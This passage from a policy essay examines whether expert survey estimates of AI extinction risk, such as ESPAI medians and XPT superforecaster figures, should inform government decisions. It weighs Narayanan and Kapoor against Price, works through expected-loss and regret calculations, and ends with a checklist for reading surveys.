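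Lord Strasburger concluded that a moratorium and binding international regulation were the only hope. Others in the debate took the danger seriously but disagreed about the remedy. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, and Lord Tarassenko thought it unenforceable. Neither objection depends on the probability of extinction, so a better survey would not have settled the argument.

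The event that an estimate refers to can also change when someone else repeats the number. In a debate earlier that month, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), Lord Fairfax said that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei as speaking of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Humanity could survive many disasters that fit this description.

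That proposal for a treaty reports ESPAI more carefully than most. It gives the 38% figure and states that respondents had to assume AI would outperform humans at every task. But it cites the figure as evidence of a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI is a significant threat, although 62% of the same respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) finds a similar problem in UN Secretary-General António Guterres's response to a 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by many prominent researchers. He treated the statement as the uniform view of experts, although they were deeply divided.

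### The case for ignoring the probabilities

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should give such estimates no role in policy. They think the existing estimates of extinction risk from AI have no basis that a government could defend in public. They do not object in principle to putting probabilities on unique events, and they accept that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers.

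Narayanan and Kapoor begin with the lack of a reference class, the set of similar past cases from which a forecaster can work out a rate. Forecasters of extinction by AI have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths, but none of these helps much in judging whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the problem is a matter of degree, since no event has one correct reference class. All-out nuclear war has never happened either, and governments still have to judge how likely it is. The lack of close precedents is a good reason to distrust precise estimates and expect a wide range, but not to go without an estimate.

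A tested theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause human extinction, but scientists have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the rate of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. For AI, the nearest equivalents are calculations of how much computing power would match a human brain, but these rest on much weaker assumptions and don't address the question of control. No one has a model of AI catastrophe that has correctly predicted anything similar.

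That leaves subjective probabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor argue nobody can check. Their example compares two forecasters who know the true chance of every event. One always states it, while the other does the same but never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better using a logarithmic score, and around a trillion using the Brier score.

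Those numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters in the example predict different events, and only 1% of the events are rare enough for the difference between the forecasters to matter. If both predicted the same events, and every event had a true chance below 1%, about a thousand events would be enough with the logarithmic score. Someone could therefore test whether a forecaster exaggerates moderately rare risks, though it would be laborious. The test would still not show that skill with floods or industrial accidents carries over to extinction by AI. The premise holds for the extinction estimates, but not for rare events in general.

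Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People may become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, which also gives them reason to fear that it could change the world for the worse. Scoring rules may also push estimates up. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% to something that then happens, which encourages forecasters with only a vague range in mind to report a number near the top of it. Self-selection could well affect ESPAI, but scoring rules cannot, because nobody scores its extinction answers.

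### What a government owes the public

The last premise is Narayanan and Kapoor's political principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stops a company from releasing an AI model openly has to explain why. A minister who relied on ESPAI's headline results could only reply that the median researcher said 5%, which is not an explanation.

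Katja Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that a government has to guess how large a technology's benefits and harms will be, whether it rushes the technology or regulates it carefully. She thinks that when no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a guess about existential risk themselves. They advise governments not to restrict AI development, partly because they think restrictions would probably increase that risk. A reader of their essay objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

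An explicit probability also exposes mistakes that a vague description would hide. Suppose an official puts the risk of extinction by AI at one in a million. She also sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack shutting down the national power grid, and says such an attack would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. These estimates are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times her total. If she had called the risk "negligible", nobody could have found the error. Numbers also let others see how much she changes her mind when new evidence arrives.

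These replies don't remove a government's duty to justify costly restrictions, because a better guess is still not a public reason. But a government also owes an explanation to people it leaves exposed to a danger, so the duty doesn't automatically favour doing nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they say policymakers should ignore surveys that only collect and combine researchers' estimates. Such a survey can legitimately refute the claim that nobody in the field is worried, and it can justify looking into the reasons for that worry, although it can't supply them.

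### Emergency rooms and courts

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss the risk. He mainly criticizes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on present harms. He says the journal's editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss the warnings with the near-certainty that such high stakes require. He sees no reason why a government shouldn't deal with both kinds of harm.

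Price borrows a comparison from another philosopher, Heather Douglas. Price reasons like an emergency room, which admits many people who turn out to be healthy because missing a heart attack is so dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor reason like a criminal court, which lets some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

Price disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor less than it seems, because they are mostly talking about different decisions. Price is setting the standard for taking a risk seriously, while Narayanan and Kapoor are setting the standard for restricting what people may do. A hospital will examine anyone with chest pain, but a surgeon needs much stronger evidence before operating. Similarly, a survey median of 5% is easily enough to justify taking extinction risk seriously, but whether it justifies a restriction depends on how much harm the restriction would do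 and how well it would work.

### Expected loss

One way to answer that question is to compare a policy's cost with the loss it can be expected to prevent:

expected benefit = probability of catastrophe × share of the risk removed × size of the loss

One imaginary policy, a testing programme for AI models, costs $5 billion and removes a thousandth of the extinction risk. Another, a worldwide halt to advanced AI, costs $100 trillion in lost growth, somewhat less than a year of world output, and removes half of the risk. If the loss of each of the 8 billion people now alive is valued at $1 million, extinction counts as a loss of $8,000 trillion.

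| Probability of catastrophe | Benefit of testing (cost: $5 billion) | Benefit of a halt (cost: $100 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $8 billion | $4 trillion |
| 1% | $80 billion | $40 trillion |
| 10% | $800 billion | $400 trillion |

Testing is worth its cost in every row, so the government can justify it without knowing which estimate is right. The halt is worthwhile only if the risk is above 2.5%. Different surveys of AI researchers have produced medians of 2% and 5%, which fall on either side of that threshold, and the median superforecaster in the XPT gave 0.38%, which is far below it.

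The halt resembles a real proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), which would ban superintelligence in the United States and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has clear rules in place. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued for the ban without relying on a survey. According to Common Dreams, he pointed out when announcing it that the people building the technology admit it could threaten humanity's future. Their admission makes the danger credible, but someone weighing a ban against its drawbacks still needs some idea of how large the danger is.

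The share of the risk that a policy removes matters just as much, and ESPAI has no question about it. If the halt removed only a tenth of the risk, perhaps because some countries carried on in secret, it would be worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe were above 12.5%. If restrictions increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, no probability of catastrophe could justify them.

A forecast of the total risk can also mislead because the forecaster may already be counting on good policy. Another reader of their essay gives the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. If everyone is sure that humanity will deflect it, the forecast probability of disaster is close to zero, but someone still has to deflect it. A researcher who answers 5% in ESPAI might mean that the risk is 20% if governments do nothing, but that governments will probably act. Another might mean that the risk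 is 5% whatever governments do. The same answer could therefore be a strong argument for government action or an argument against it.

### Pascal's mugging

Expected-value calculations have a well-known weakness. In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use magic powers to kill a trillion people if you refuse. You don't believe him, but if he keeps raising the number of victims, the expected loss from refusing eventually exceeds the value of the wallet. Minimizing expected loss would then mean handing over the wallet, so something must be wrong with using that as a rule.

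Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry about his principle, since anybody could block any project by describing a bad enough disaster. He answers that the probabilities people claim for AI catastrophe are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor reject those probabilities, but Price's reply doesn't require one as high as the survey median. It works as long as a reader can't be almost certain that the worried researchers are wrong, and such certainty is hard to defend when the two sides in the XPT failed to persuade each other.

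The reply also works less well when a calculation includes future generations. The table counts only people alive today, and on that basis the halt is worthwhile if the risk is at least 2.5%. If the table also counted future people, and they outnumbered present people by a million to one, the halt would be worthwhile at a risk of 1 in 40 million. At that point the probability hardly matters, and almost any precaution passes. Almost any argument for building AI faster would pass too, if faster AI had a tiny chance of saving humanity from a pandemic or an asteroid. A government can avoid most of this problem by checking whether a policy is still worthwhile when it counts only people alive today.

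### Jones on growth and extinction

In 2024 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In a simple version, AI raises the growth rate to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year, and society decides how long to keep using it. It should continue as long as

growth rate > annual risk × value of life

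Here the value of life is what people would give for an extra year of life, measured in years of their ordinary consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States, so the right-hand side starts at 6% and society goes ahead. As people get richer, additional goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more. Society should stop when the value of life reaches 10.

How soon society should stop depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption fades. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, society should continue for 40 years, with consumption growing about 55-fold and a 33% chance of extinction along the way. If the benefit fades faster, at a rate many economists consider realistic, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of about 4%.

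If the annual risk is 2%, the right-hand side starts at 12% and society should not begin at all, under either assumption. Over ten years, annual risks of 1% and 2% amount to about 10% and 18%. Researchers' estimates differ by far more than that gap, so a government can't use them to determine which case it is in. Even an exact probability would not settle the decision, because people who agreed on it could still disagree about the value of becoming very rich.

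Jones also found that people should accept much more risk if AI would lengthen their lives, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. A survey that covers only catastrophe leaves out this possible benefit, which also matters to the decision.

### Setting a limit on acceptable risk

Regulators often set a level of risk that nobody may exceed, rather than weighing costs and benefits case by case. Price suggests commercial aviation as a very crude guide for AI. It has about 100,000 flights a day and roughly three serious accidents a year, or about one per 10 million flights. He thinks a technology that threatens the whole species should be at least that safe.

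But a flight lasts a few hours, while the forecasts for AI cover many decades. A fairer comparison is a person who takes ten flights a year for 75 years and so faces about a 1 in 13,000 chance of being in a serious accident. The superforecasters' 0.38% is still about 50 times as high, and ESPAI's 5% is more than 600 times as high. AI's risk exceeds a limit like this on both estimates, so it makes no difference which group is right. The risk would fall below the limit on the public's median estimate of 1 in 30 million, which people gave after seeing examples of rare events.

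Such a limit is only as good as the risk estimate that regulators compare with it. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, NASA's managers told investigators that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. As Price recounts, the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, who put the risk at about 1 in 100. Two shuttles were lost in 135 flights, so the engineers were about right. They made their estimate without large statistical trials, which supports Price's view that rough expert estimates can be worth having. But they knew the shuttle in detail and had data on its parts, and nobody has that kind of knowledge about a future superintelligence.

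AI researchers may not mean their numbers as engineers do. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand inside an AI lab for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while hardly anyone outside would accept such a risk from a plane, a drug or a reactor. Someone who says 10% to express uncertainty has not certified that the risk is 10%, or that it is below 1 in 13,000. A regulator that requires developers to prove their systems safe could reasonably treat this as a failure to do so, but one that has to prove danger before it acts could do little with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it is still hard to say how likely loss of control would have to be before governments should require safeguards.

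### Policies that hold across a range

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer government policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The imaginary testing programme would meet this standard if it also prevented at least $5 billion of ordinary damage, such as fraud and cyberattacks. Some real proposals probably meet it too. The UK government commissioned the research organisation RAND to study emergencies in which people lose control of an AI system. According to the House of Lords Library, RAND's recommendations include a shared definition of loss of control, clear procedures for raising the alarm, protection for whistleblowers and plans for containment. These measures cost little compared with a halt, and several would be useful after any serious AI failure.

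A policy chosen because it helps even if the risk is low may do too little if the risk is high. Testing alone, for example, would be a poor response to a 10% risk. Policymakers can give equal weight to both ends of the range by comparing policies on regret, which is how much worse a policy turns out than the best one available.

If the government chooses testing and the risk is 10%, it forgoes a net gain of about $300 trillion from the halt. If it chooses the halt and the risk is 0.1%, it wastes about $96 trillion. A government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret should therefore choose the halt. But if the highest plausible risk is 1%, the halt loses money at every point in the range, so testing is better. A government using robust methods still needs the surveys to help it decide where the plausible range ends.

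### Finding out before deciding

When a decision is this sensitive to an unknown number, learning more about the number can be worth a great deal. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is 10% and an 80% chance that it is 0.1%. Her overall estimate is about 2.1%, just too low to justify the halt. If research could establish which figure is right, there would be a 20% chance that she would order the halt and gain $300 trillion, so the answer has an expected value of $60 trillion. A project with a one in a thousand chance of finding it would be worth up to $60 billion.

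The same example shows that weak evidence can change a close decision. If a survey result is twice as likely when the risk is high, her estimate rises to 3.4% and the halt becomes worthwhile on average. But a small change in her guess of that likelihood ratio could reverse the decision again. Finding the answer would still be worth about $64 trillion to her, so she has good reason to pay for research before committing, provided the answer can arrive in time and a halt remains possible.

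*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) responds to experts' disagreement about loss of control by calling for better ways to assess the risk. It suggests estimating how likely each of the most promising methods of controlling AI is to succeed. Such estimates would help a government more than another survey of the total risk, because they concern what a policy can change.

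### A checklist for reading or commissioning a survey

Anyone who reads a survey, or pays for a new one, can learn most of what matters by checking eight things.

1. Event: What exactly did respondents have to estimate? The University of Queensland (2026) announced that experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic AI outcomes within five years. In that study, losses of $100 billion could count as a catastrophe, so the figure says little about extinction. A new survey should ask about extinction and disempowerment separately. Its organisers should also copy AI Impacts, which had test respondents explain aloud what they thought each question meant.

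2. Horizon: By when would the event have to happen? A survey that asks the same people about 2030, 2050 and 2100 can show whether they paid attention to the dates, because their answers should never fall as the deadline moves further away.

3. Condition: What did respondents have to assume? The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* separates answers by safeguards, and the Forecasting Research Institute separates LEAP's by the pace of AI progress. A government that is considering a particular policy should ask for the risk with it and without it, since the difference is what the policy would achieve.

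4. Format: How did respondents give their answers? ESPAI's request for a probability and the open question from Karanam and her colleagues gave very different pictures of the same field. New surveys should give random groups different formats, including percentages and "1 in X".

5. Sample: Whom did the organisers invite, how many replied and how might the others differ? AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 to take part. If their answers differ from everyone else's, the ordinary sample is probably biased.

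6. Spread: How far apart were the answers? A report should give at least the share of respondents who said 0%, the middle half of the answers and the share who said 10% or more.

7. Pooling rule: How did the analysts combine the answers? They should choose the rule before they see the data and publish the individual answers so that others can try a different one.

8. Scored questions: Did respondents also predict anything that will soon have a known outcome? Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, because people can build a track record on them. A survey could include ten such questions with deadlines in the next two years, some about what AI can do and others about how companies and governments respond to its failures. It should also ask for the reasons behind the extinction estimates, so that a minister who cites the result can explain it.
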